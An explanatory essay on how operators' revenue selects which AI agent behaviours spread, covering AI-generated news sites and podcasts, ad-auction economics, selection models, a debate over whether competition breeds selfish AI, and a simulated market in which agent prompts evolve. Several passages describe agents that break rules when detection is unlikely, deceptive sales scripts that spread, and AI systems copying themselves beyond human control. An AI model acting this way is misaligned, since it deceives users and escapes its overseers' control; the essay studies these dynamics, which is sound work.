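# How Operators' Revenue Selects Which AI Agent Behaviours Spread

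## Developers, operators and platforms: who deploys agents and who pays

Many AI systems on the internet earn money for people who did not build them. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some autonomy, such as publishing articles, answering customers or placing trades. Its operator, the person who runs it, usually rents or downloads a model from a company like OpenAI, adds instructions and tools, and keeps the revenue. If one way of running agents earns more than another, operators keep it, expand it and copy it, so the behaviours it involves become more common. This change is called market selection, and it can favour behaviour that the model's maker never wanted.

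In April 2026 Ibnul Jaif Farabi, an IT engineer in New York, was publishing AI-made look-alikes of 75 successful history podcasts, according to Podnews' *The company cloning famous podcasts*. Each episode had four ads by default. The hosting company, RSS.com, kept 30% of the ad revenue until it stopped the payments and then removed the shows. By November, according to Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026), he was producing over 2,000 podcasts a day, more than a hundred hours of audio, under a brand that resembled an existing sports network. No host that shares ad revenue would take him, so he hosted the shows himself and asked for donations.

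### The parties and what each controls

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and sets its default behaviour, including what it refuses to do. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can watch how people use it and close accounts. A developer that releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) gives up both powers, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model.

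Podnews, whose editor advises RSS.com, does not name the model behind Farabi's shows. The roles are clearer in an experiment by the technology news site 404 Media, in which a journalist spent $365.63 on a fully automatic news site that ran on ChatGPT. On one day in June 2024, the automatic site published 53 articles, including an uncredited copy of a story the journalist had published the same day. OpenAI was the developer and the journalist was the operator, meaning the person or firm that deploys the agent, chooses its instructions and tools, and collects the revenue.

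Operators of this kind are often very small. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that the French investigative journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French. Fewer than 300 publishers launched over three quarters of them. Most of these publishers are individuals or tiny firms, though about a hundred run more than 20 sites each. The operator's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In AutoBait, the subject of Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation*, the prompts called for shock and strong emotion.

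A platform is the service through which agents or their output reach an audience. It controls distribution and often the money too. Brown Brothers Media bought established news sites and filled them with AI-written articles. In 2025 it said its network had passed 50 million page views a month, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, the same reporters wrote in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), and the company stopped publishing within two weeks of their first article.

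Google also runs the largest network for placing ads on other people's websites. An older ProPublica investigation put its reach at more than two million sites and found that Google, more than any other company, determines what online ads cost and who receives the money. Anyone with a website could apply to join. After Google acted against one publisher's site, it let him open another and keep earning. This makes the network an open ecosystem, which is a setting that almost anyone can enter with little or no prior approval.

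The payer gives the operator money, and the user reads or hears what the agent produces, or talks to the agent. On a subscription app they are usually the same person, who can cancel. On an ad-funded page they are different people, and neither is well placed to object, because the advertiser seldom looks at the page and the reader has no payment to withhold.

### Ways of earning and their paid metrics

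Every scheme for paying operators bases the payment on some measured quantity, called the paid metric. An operator can raise this metric without supplying what the payer hoped to buy, and who loses when that happens depends on the scheme.

| Source of revenue | Payer | Paid metric | Who bears the harm if an operator games the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad impressions | Advertisers | Ads shown, priced per thousand | Advertisers, who pay for views without effect; readers; publishers who lose the ad money |
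| Platform payouts | A platform's fund or its share of ad revenue | Views, streams or minutes watched | Other creators, if they share a fixed pool; otherwise the platform or its advertisers |
| Subscriptions | Subscribers | Paying accounts and renewals | Subscribers, who may stay because of pressure or dependence |
| Commissions | Sellers | Sales or sign-ups credited to the operator | Sellers, if the sale would have happened anyway; buyers, if the agent steers them to a worse product |
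| Fees per task | Clients | Tasks that the client or an automatic check accepts | Clients, when work passes the check and fails in use |
| Trading profit | Other traders | Gain in the account | Other traders, if the agent manipulates prices |

Donations, Farabi's fallback, sit outside these schemes, since the giver decides what to reward.

Manach reports that two publishers earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles on Android phones and in Google's app. By his account, readers stayed on the deceptive articles to scrutinise them and write complaints, and Google's recommendation system treated the extra time as a sign that they liked the content. He is inferring how the ranking works from outside Google, but his explanation fits a system that measures how long readers stay and not their reasons for staying.

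Some of the harm falls on people outside the transaction. *The Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper, published an article about a pole vaulter, and 17 minutes later an AI-made podcast released an episode that repeated almost all of the article's facts and several of its phrases. The podcast belonged to a network of at least 433 shows that released roughly 11,000 episodes a day, according to Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day*. The network's creator called such cases errors and a tiny fraction of its output. Because the newspaper neither pays the operator nor uses the podcast, its loss affects the operator only if the newspaper complains or sues.

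### How an automatically placed web ad is sold

Advertising funds much of the activity that investigators have documented, and software handles nearly every step of selling the ads.

The sale begins when a person arrives at the site from a search result, a recommendation, a link or an ad that the site's operator has bought. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes a recent example of bought traffic, in which ads showing AI-generated women offer personalised companionship, and people who click land on paid search results and AI-written pages full of other companies' ads. DoubleVerify, a firm that sells checks on ad quality, counted over two million visits a month to these networks of sites in early 2026 and estimated that one network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

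While the page loads, an auction for its ad slots takes place in a fraction of a second. The site's supply-side platform, which sells ad space for publishers, offers each slot on an exchange, along with some information about the page and the visitor. Demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers, bid without any person on the buying side looking at the page, and the highest eligible bid normally wins. Buyers and sellers quote prices as CPM, the cost of one thousand impressions.

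The visitor's browser then loads the winning ad, and the systems involved record an impression. Verification software can check its viewability, which is whether the ad had a chance to be seen. The usual industry standard requires at least half of an ordinary display ad to be on screen for one continuous second. The software can also check for invalid traffic, which is any view or click that does not come from a real, interested person, such as a bot's. Some checks run before the bid, and others afterwards, when the buyer can refuse to pay or claim the money back. Finally, the advertiser pays for the impressions that were not rejected, the intermediaries take their fees, and the operator gets the rest.

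A made-for-advertising (MFA) site, which exists mainly to show many ads to cheaply acquired visitors, can pass all of these checks. Communications of the ACM's *Abusing AI for Advertising* explains that most visitors leave such a site without doing anything, but the ads still count as viewed and the owner earns money. Rocky Moss, who runs an auditing firm, told the magazine that the sites survive because they bring in real people. Some also stack ads on top of one another, so that advertisers pay for ads nobody could see, but MFA sites can make money without doing this.

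Suppose a page shows each visitor ten ads at $6 per thousand impressions, which brings in six cents a visit. If four of those cents reach the operator, every visitor who costs less than four cents to attract adds to profit once the cost of the article is covered. The operator can raise profit by showing more ads per page, attracting visitors for less, or spending less on writing. The article's accuracy affects profit only if it changes one of these quantities.

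Advertisers keep buying space on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites partly because it is cheap. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, found that these sites took 21% of impressions and 15% of spending, which implies that their cost per thousand impressions (CPM) was about two thirds of that elsewhere. Buying there helps marketing managers meet targets for a low CPM, and the intermediaries earn a fee on each sale.

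### How a profitable behaviour spreads

A behaviour that pays can become more common by exit, by copying or by adjustment.

The simplest way revenue selects behaviours is through exit. Operators who lose money stop, and the behaviours of those who remain make up a larger share of the total. Inception Point AI, a podcast company with eight staff, earned its money from automatically placed ads and needed only about 20 listeners per episode to make a profit, according to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*. By September 2026 the company had changed its name and line of business, and its network was down to 300 active shows, which it no longer tried to monetise. This looks like exit, though the cause is uncertain. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) raised the possibility that the catalogue had been for publicity, which the chief executive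 denied.

Operators exit slowly when their costs are close to zero. Podnews gives Farabi's apparent cost as five cents, without a unit. If that is the price of one episode, four ads at an assumed CPM of $10 would cover it with two listeners, even after a host took 30%. His network apparently had 158,208 downloads in 30 days, or between two and three per episode at his stated rate of output. Such an operator can stay in business, or keep a hobby going, with an audience too small to support a firm that has eight salaries to pay.

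To copy a method, operators only need to see that it succeeds. In 2024 a Serbian DJ, Nebojša Vujinović, said that he owned more than 2,000 websites, including *The Hairpin*, once a well-known women's blog. The reporter Kate Knibbs says in WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* that she confirmed a few dozen. Brown Brothers Media has used much the same method with *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily*. One operator may have imitated the other, or both may have separately noticed that an old name still attracts readers.

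Manach's larger count points the same way, rising from about 75 French sites in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025 and 15,000 by July 2026. Part of that rise must come from his looking harder. He also reports that established French publishers have taken up the practice, including a large media group where half the journalists on some sites were AI inventions.

In adjustment, an operator changes the prompts, topics or model towards whatever earns more. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence operations, followed 26 AI-run YouTube channels with a combined total of over 1.8 billion lifetime views. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They then shifted together to the war in Ukraine, and some later turned to Iran. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026)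 describes the pattern as consistent with testing which themes draw the most engagement. But the news was also changing, which could also explain the shifts, and DFRLab could not establish whether the channels receive any of the revenue from the ads on their videos. Inception Point tested ideas more explicitly. AI models searched the internet for promising ones, and the staff would, in TheWrap's words, "see what sticks."

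None of this depends on what the developer intends. The developer's training affects which behaviours are easy to produce, and its refusals can make some of them expensive, but the operator's income decides which ones last. Exit does not depend on the operator's understanding either. An operator who happens to profit from a randomly chosen prompt stays in business, and the prompt stays in use. A copier has to notice who is earning but need not know why, and may copy a harmful habit along with the part that earns money. Only adjustment requires foresight, because the operator has to choose a change expecting it to bring in more money. Formal models of selection can therefore describe the outcome with growth rates, without including motives.

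### Kinds of evidence, and the step from bots to agents

The best evidence would be a record of many operators over time, showing what each agent did, what it earned, and whether the operator then dropped, expanded or changed it. Hardly anyone outside the platforms could compile one. Researchers have instead built simulated markets and trained models under chosen rewards, where they can vary the payment rule and see whether behaviour changes. These experiments can show that the payment rule caused the change, but only within the market the researchers designed.

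Field evidence involves real money but gives researchers much less control than experiments do. Measurements of ad spending show where budgets go, and fraud investigations sometimes recover an operator's accounts or prompts. Both over-represent operations that were large or careless enough to be noticed, while failed ones go unrecorded. Platform payouts, app audits and marketplace records can show a behaviour alongside the metric the operator is paid for, but they seldom include the operator's costs, so high revenue can be mistaken for high profit.

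Much of the field evidence also concerns content pipelines and older bots. In a pipeline, a person fixes the sequence of steps in advance, such as finding a story, rewriting it and publishing it. Farabi describes himself as "one person using AI agents", but it is unclear how much the agents decide. The payment rules are the same whether a script or an agent produced the page, so it is reasonable to infer that exit and copying operate on agents too. Still, agents might differ. An agent with a revenue target and access to its own sales figures could adjust its own behaviour and find methods its operator never considered. It might also refuse an instruction that a script would carry out. And because thousands of operators may rent the same few models, a developer can change the behaviour of all their agents with one update, which nobody could do with scattered bots.

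## A model of how revenue selects behaviour

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) rejected the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit and explained market outcomes by selection instead. He argued that every choice has a range of possible outcomes, and nobody can know in advance which choice will earn the most. Economists can still predict which kinds of firm will become common, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners intended.

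In his illustration, travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so anyone who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be once the other travellers run out of fuel. If the stations move to a different road, a new pattern of travel appears, even though no traveller has changed course. Revenue is the operators' fuel, and a platform that changes its payment rule changes which agent behaviours earn it.

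Alchian then added people who imitate success and learn by trial and error. He wrote that how common a behaviour becomes depends on the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. Cheap agents make it more likely that somebody tries a behaviour. A journalist who can launch an automatic news site for $365.63 can try methods that no publisher would have hired staff for.

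He also warned against reading too much into survival. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. A content operator who has earned money for years may have a good method or may just be lucky, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many operators started.

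Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the idea into formal models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines, which are settled ways of doing things. A firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory and looks for new ones, or copies a competitor's, when they are not. Profitable firms expand, which spreads their routines. Nelson and Winter thought that much of a routine consisted of employees' habits, which made it hard to copy. An operator's routine consists largely of text, such as prompts and tool settings, so anyone who gets the files can reproduce it exactly, but they don't also get the operator's audience and accounts.

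### Profit and growth

An operator's profit on one unit of activity, such as a page, a conversation or a finished task, is:

profit = (payment rate × paid metric) − cost − (chance of detection × loss if detected)

The payment rate is the money the operator receives for each unit of the paid metric, after the platform takes its share. For example, if the metric is ad impressions and the operator receives $6 per thousand, the payment rate is 0.6 cents. Cost includes computing, buying visitors, any human checking and getting round a developer's refusals.

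The chance of detection is the probability that a platform, payer or court identifies the behaviour and acts on it. This chance is zero for conduct that breaks no rule, even if the conduct is very harmful. The loss includes forfeited earnings, fines and the expense of starting again with a new account.

The model has no separate term for harm to readers. An unpriced trait is a feature of an agent's behaviour that affects people but does not change the operator's revenue. Accuracy on an ad-funded page is often an unpriced trait.

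To get from profit to prevalence, divide what a method earns by what it costs. This is its return. If operators put their earnings back into the method that produced them, each method's share of the invested money changes like this:

new share = old share × (return of the method ÷ average return)

Biologists and economists call this the replicator rule. Methods with above-average returns gain share, and a profitable method loses share if its return is below average. Imitation can lead to nearly the same rule without strict reinvestment. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this happens if people occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and switch to that person's method with a probability proportional to how much more it earned.

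### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A careful article costs $100 and earns $150, or 1.5 times its cost. A mass-produced page costs $2.25 and earns $9, or 4 times its cost. Operators start with $10,000 between them and put 1% of it into mass production and the rest into careful articles. In each round they publish, collect the revenue and reinvest all of it in the method that earned it.

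| Rounds completed | Money in careful articles | Money in mass production | Share in mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,900 | $100 | 1.0% |
| 1 | $14,850 | $400 | 2.6% |
| 2 | $22,275 | $1,600 | 6.7% |
| 3 | $33,413 | $6,400 | 16.1% |
| 4 | $50,119 | $25,600 | 33.8% |
| 5 | $75,178 | $102,400 | 57.7% |

The average return in the first round is 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 4, or 1.525, so mass production's share of the money rises to 1% × 4 ÷ 1.525, the 2.6% in the second row. After five rounds its share is about 58%. Its share of published items is much larger, because the money now pays for about 45,500 pages and only 750 articles. Nobody gave up careful work, which was profitable in every round, and spending on it grew more than sevenfold.

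This happens only if the comparison is per dollar. The careful article makes more profit per item, $50 against $6.75. If a platform let each operator publish only one item a day, operators would profit more from careful articles, but an operator who can open a hundred accounts escapes that limit.

Now suppose the platform refuses to pay for some of the mass-produced pages. The expected return on mass production becomes 4 × (1 − the fraction refused). If the platform refuses less than 62.5% of the pages, mass production continues to gain share. At 62.5%, its return equals the other method's 1.5 and the shares stop changing. Mass production breaks even at 75%. In general, the fraction that equalises the returns of two methods is 1 − (lower return ÷ higher return).

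Cheaper production raises the threshold. If a page costs 22.5 cents and still earns $9, it returns 40 times its cost, and the platform has to catch 96.25% of such pages. Wrongly refusing payment also raises the threshold. If the platform refuses to pay for one careful article in ten, careful work returns only 1.35 times its cost, and the original threshold rises from 62.5% to 66.25%.

A heavier penalty lowers the detection threshold. The calculation so far assumes that a detected page costs the operator only that page's $9. If the total loss were $90, detecting 6.25% of pages would be enough, provided the platform could collect the $90. An operator who withdraws earnings quickly and opens a new account under another name may have almost nothing to lose.

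### When audiences and budgets run out

Readers have limited time and advertisers have limited budgets, so returns fall as a method spreads. The example leaves this out by assuming that the ten-thousandth page earns as much as the first.

Suppose mass-produced pages can bring in at most $50,000 a round in total. Operators who compare returns will add pages until revenue falls to $1.50 per dollar spent. That happens when they spend $33,333 on about 14,800 pages, which earn $3.38 each. Mass production then stays at that level.

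A general fall in ad prices hurts careful publishers more because their margin is thinner. If everyone's revenue drops by a third, the careful article only covers its $100 cost, while the cheap page still brings in $6 against a cost of $2.25. Mass producers can cause such a fall by flooding ad exchanges with ad space. The careful publisher may then close even though its readers value the work as much as before.

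When traffic is limited, operators bid against each other for visitors, which raises their costs. Once each cheap page needs $3.75 of bought traffic, its total cost is $6 and its return is 1.5. A publisher whose readers come directly to its site avoids this expense, which is one way a good reputation can outweigh a large difference in writing costs.

### Traits that nobody pays for

The replicator rule tracks whole methods. To follow the average of a single trait, such as accuracy, one can use an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970:

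w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is each operator's value of the trait, *w* is that operator's return, and a bar marks an average. On the right, Δ*z* is the change in *z* as a method passes from one round to the next. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if operators with more of the trait earn more, and E is the average over operators.

The covariance term measures selection. In the worked example, let *z* be 1 for money in mass production and 0 for money in careful work. The covariance in the first round is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2.5, or about 0.025. Dividing by the average return of 1.525 gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points, as in the table.

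The last term covers everything that changes a method while it stays in use, including faulty copying and deliberate edits. If a developer updates a model and every agent built on it becomes two points more accurate, their average accuracy rises by two points even if accurate operators earn no more than others. The equation requires only that each version resemble the one before, as Hendrycks points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), so it does not depend on genes.

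Selection on one trait can also move another. Traits that tend to change together are correlated traits, and in 1979 the biologist Russell Lande gave the rule for them:

Δz̄ = Gβ

The selection gradient β lists how much each trait raises the relative return when the other traits stay the same. The covariance matrix G records how much each trait varies and how the traits vary together. The response is their product, Gβ.

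Take another invented case, in which someone scores websites from 0 to 100 for sensationalism and for accuracy. Each trait has a variance of 100, and the covariance between them is −60, so more sensational sites tend to be less accurate. One extra point of sensationalism raises the relative return by 2%, and accuracy has no effect on it. Then:

- sensationalism changes by 100 × 0.02 + (−60) × 0 = +2 points a round
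- accuracy changes by (−60) × 0.02 + 100 × 0 = −1.2 points a round

Accuracy falls even though no payer objects to it and no operator set out to reduce it. It would hold steady if each point of accuracy raised the return by 1.2%. If the covariance were +60, accuracy would instead rise by 1.2 points a round without anyone paying for it, so the direction of change has to be measured.

The G matrix describes what animals' offspring inherit, and its counterpart for operators describes which behaviours are copied together. Someone who copies a rival's whole prompt also copies its careless sourcing, while someone who copies only the headlines does not. The matrix also changes over time because selection reduces the differences it acts on, so multiplying the 1.2 points by fifty may not give a reliable estimate of the change over fifty rounds.

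One reason for a negative covariance is that measured and unmeasured work compete for the same effort. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employer who can measure one of a worker's tasks but not the other. If the worker finds time on either task equally tiring, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other, and the employer may do better with a fixed wage. The standard example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

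A platform in an open ecosystem can hardly pay a fixed wage, because offering one to anyone who signs up would attract people who do nothing. It has to pay by some metric, so people continue to neglect the task that the metric doesn't reward.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) adds buyers who cannot judge quality before they pay. Suppose space on careful pages is worth $10 per thousand impressions to an advertiser and space on junk pages is worth $2. If the advertiser cannot tell them apart and half the supply is junk, it will offer at most $6. Careful publishers who need $7 then leave, and the remaining space is worth $2. Real ad buyers know more than this, since some of the discount on made-for-advertising sites presumably reflects what they suspect. But each buyer who cannot check quality pushes the price towards the average, which reduces what better suppliers earn.

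### When clickbait and quality rise together

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) shows that gaming a metric and investing in quality can increase together, although the discussion so far suggests that gaming drives out quality. In its model, two or more creators each make one item and choose how much to invest in quality and how much to use gaming, such as a sensational title. Both raise engagement. Gaming costs less, but users dislike it and differ in how much of it they tolerate. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user would not reject. A creator earns 1 for being shown and pays the cost of production whether or not the item is shown.

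In one version, a user's benefit from an item is quality − (gaming ÷ tolerance) + a baseline, where gaming means tactics such as clickbait. Engagement is quality plus gaming, and the creator's cost is quality plus γ × gaming, where γ is between 0 and 1. The user leaves if the benefit is negative. Beyond a certain point, a creator who adds gaming must also add quality to keep the user, and competing creators add only as much quality as they need. With a tolerance of 2 and a baseline of 1, two units of gaming require no quality, four units require one, and six require two.

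Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some resources, an item with more gaming has quality at least as high as an item with less gaming. Gaming and quality are complements in this case because users tolerate more gaming when quality is higher.

They also prove that raising the cost of gaming lowers the average quality that users consume, again if all users are alike. Creators will not spend more than the prize of 1. With a tolerance of 1 and a baseline of zero, they must match each unit of gaming with a unit of quality, and the pair costs 1 + γ, where γ is the cost of the gaming. Creators can therefore produce up to one unit of quality if gaming is free, but only two thirds of a unit if γ is 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, which would lower the cost of gaming.

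Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. This happens when users are alike and even an item made with no effort has some value to them. Creators add clickbait until the user is barely willing to stay, which they have no reason to do under random recommendations. When users differ greatly in how much clickbait they tolerate, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Creators then compete for separate groups, and they invest less because winning each group brings a smaller reward. For some mixtures of two user types, however, engagement ranking does better than random recommendations.

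To test this, Immorlica and colleagues used survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about posts in their feeds. They treated the anger readers perceived in a post as a sign of gaming and its likes as a sign of quality. The rank correlation between the two was 0.131 in the engagement-based feeds and 0.086 in the chronological ones, with almost no correlation among non-political posts in the chronological feeds. These results support the model only weakly. Likes are also a form of engagement, so angry posts could collect more of them without being better.

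The theorem about gaming costs seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, in which making mass production less profitable slows its spread, but the two differ on when the user can leave. Immorlica and colleagues assume that users know whether an item is worth their time before they consume it, which is roughly right for a channel they already follow. On a made-for-advertising page, the ads count as viewed before the visitor can judge the page, so the operator doesn't need to add quality as compensation. The earlier arithmetic is therefore the better guide for such pages.

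### When markets select good conduct

Markets reward good conduct when it changes one of the five quantities in the profit expression. One of these is the paid metric, which good conduct changes when it leads customers to buy again. A $10 monthly subscription might cost the operator $6 a month to provide well and $2 to provide badly. Bad service earns $8 before the customer leaves after the first month. Good service earns $4 a month for as long as the customer stays, which adds up to more than $8 on average if the chance of staying another month is above one half.

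The calculation changes if customers are easy to replace. An operator who can find a new subscriber each month for less than $4 earns more by serving all of them badly. The need for renewals also doesn't protect customers who renew for reasons other than satisfaction, such as dependence or a hidden cancellation button.

When buyers can inspect quality before paying, it affects the price. For example, a client who runs a program before accepting it will pay for code that works. But the client's check covers only some qualities, and the client may not learn for a year whether the code is easy to maintain.

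Reputation lets one customer's experience affect what the next will pay. This works only if an identity is expensive to replace, and on many platforms a new name is free. People can also sell a reputation. Brown Brothers Media and Nebojša Vujinović bought the names of established sites, and readers who trusted those names had no warning that someone else was now using them.

Liability works through the last term of the profit expression. Unlike the other conditions, it can protect people who never deal with the operator, such as the student newspaper whose story an AI-made podcast repeated. To deter harmful conduct, the expected loss has to exceed what the operator gains from it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that liability deters less when the person who causes harm cannot pay for it. Many operators are individuals with few assets, possibly in another country, so a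 court judgment may cost them little. Platforms and developers have more to lose, so liability might change their conduct even where it cannot reach the operator.

### Is this evolution, and who is the breeder?

Some researchers think competition will shape AI systems as natural selection shaped animals. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Operators' methods meet all three conditions.

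Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent's design spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) extends the reasoning to consumer products and predicts a "survival of the most addictive".

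In the profit expression, the option to break a rule has value only if the extra revenue exceeds the chance of detection times the loss. Under strict enforcement the option is worth nothing, and an agent that misjudges the odds will lose money by having it. Hendrycks' conclusion is therefore strongest where detection is rare or penalties are small, as in many open ecosystems.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe two kinds of scenario in their 2026 paper on evolvable AI, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces. Humans set the criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They write that cheating and parasitism appear reliably in ecosystems, even in very simple systems.

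One example is Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs that Thomas Ray built. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure in it was to copy quickly. Programs became shorter and shorter, and some began to run the copying code of others. Ray had not rewarded parasitism, but parasites did not need to carry that code themselves.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks' conclusion, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders made the descendants of wolves mostly meek, since dogs that attacked people rarely got to reproduce. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, keep and release. They call this domestication, but add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an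 army might develop lethal AI.

Müller and colleagues object that even if companies select for docility, the operators of downstream platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that this can happen but still considers it breeding, by people who want those traits. He compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes, where the harm comes from the pursuit of profit. He also expects many breeders with different preferences to produce many kinds of AI, making it less likely that they all converge on one dangerous type.

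*Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is similarly relaxed. It argues that buyers reward usefulness and also sycophancy, and that the main danger comes from military customers. The argument is plausible where users pay and can judge the product, but less so for ad-funded pages, whose readers are not the customers.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too, because people can test complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

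Operators who chase revenue are breeders by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, since they decide which agents to copy and which to shut down. But unlike a dog breeder, who looks at the dog, an operator may look only at a sales figure. A platform's ranking system and competitors' behaviour set the criterion behind that figure, and no operator chose it. Boudry's point about varied preferences is also weaker here. Dog owners wanted different dogs, but operators on the same platform all want revenue, so the method that earns most attracts all of them. Convergence is less likely across revenue schemes, because a subscription and an ad auction pay for different behaviour.

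Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases between deliberate breeding and natural selection, where people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. Boudry and Friederich also discuss this category, which fits most operators better than either side's main term. An operator who keeps a prompt because it earned the most selects every trait that came with it, including ones they have never examined.

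Boudry also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. This is largely true of the model's weights, at least when one operator's revenue has no influence on the next round of training. But it is not true of the operator's methods, because a sales script that misleads customers and earns more will stay in use and other operators will copy it. Deceptive methods can therefore accumulate even if the model has no goals of its own.

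The ecosystem description would fit if agents kept their own revenue, paid for their own computing and launched copies without anyone's approval. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, so the remaining technical step may be small. They want reproduction to stay under centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, but control is already split among thousands of independent operators. Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For agents that earn money, one possible measure is the share of decisions to copy or expand an agent that people still make.

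## Simulated markets in which agents are copied or rewrite themselves

In a simulated market, researchers can replace people in those decisions with a fixed rule that removes some agents and copies others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay.

All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before each task. In each round they all got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed between rounds.

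### Two payment rules

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it lost 500 units for a wrong answer but paid nothing for output, however long. In the other, it paid one unit for each token of output (a word or piece of a word), and wrong answers carried no penalty.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program deleted it. The program then picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a new agent, which started with 1,000 units. Each market ran for 25 rounds, and Pilgrim and colleagues repeated it ten times. They also ran a neutral condition without money, in which the program deleted two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

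Under these rules, an agent breaks even in the first market if 80% of its answers are right, and in the second if it uses 100 tokens per answer. The first agents in both markets lost more than 200 units a round on average, enough to bankrupt them in about five rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with surviving descendants (of 20) |
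|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost 500 units | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Each token costs 1 unit | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The token charge shortened the answers but also made nine in ten of them wrong, even though nothing in the payment rule penalised correct answers. Late prompts in the first market include the line "Double-check your calculations", while one in the second begins "You are a silent calculator".

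Accuracy fell because Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so the model could work through a long multiplication only by writing out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. Token use and accuracy are therefore correlated traits in any market, because of how the model works. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew of this link. Their experiment shows that selection can move a trait nobody pays for, but not how often such links occur in operators' markets.

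Selection was also severe. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder.

### Why the neutral condition matters

If a model that rewrites prompts tends to add advice such as "work step by step", accuracy will rise over the generations even when nobody selects for it. The last term of the Price equation measures this effect.

The neutral runs estimate that effect. Their accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for the study's twelve tests (p = 0.117). With only ten runs, a real bias could easily fail to reach significance, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule one out.

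Where errors cost money, accuracy rose 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral runs, so the full rise probably overstates the effect of selection. Drift alone could explain the increase in tokens there. Where tokens cost money, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral runs. That gap is much larger than the fall from 37%, because accuracy drifted upward in the runs without selection.

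### Why the agents could not have been scheming

Pilgrim and colleagues ruled out scheming, in which an agent works out what pays and conceals its purpose, as one possible explanation for AI agents behaving badly for profit. Nobody told the agents that they earned money or could go bankrupt, and they had no memory and received no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts also had no information about the payment rule.

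Agents that gave useless answers were following an instruction to keep quiet, which was common because agents with wordier prompts had gone bankrupt. An inspector checking one of these agents for bad intentions would have found an obedient model, and would have needed the population's history to explain its behaviour.

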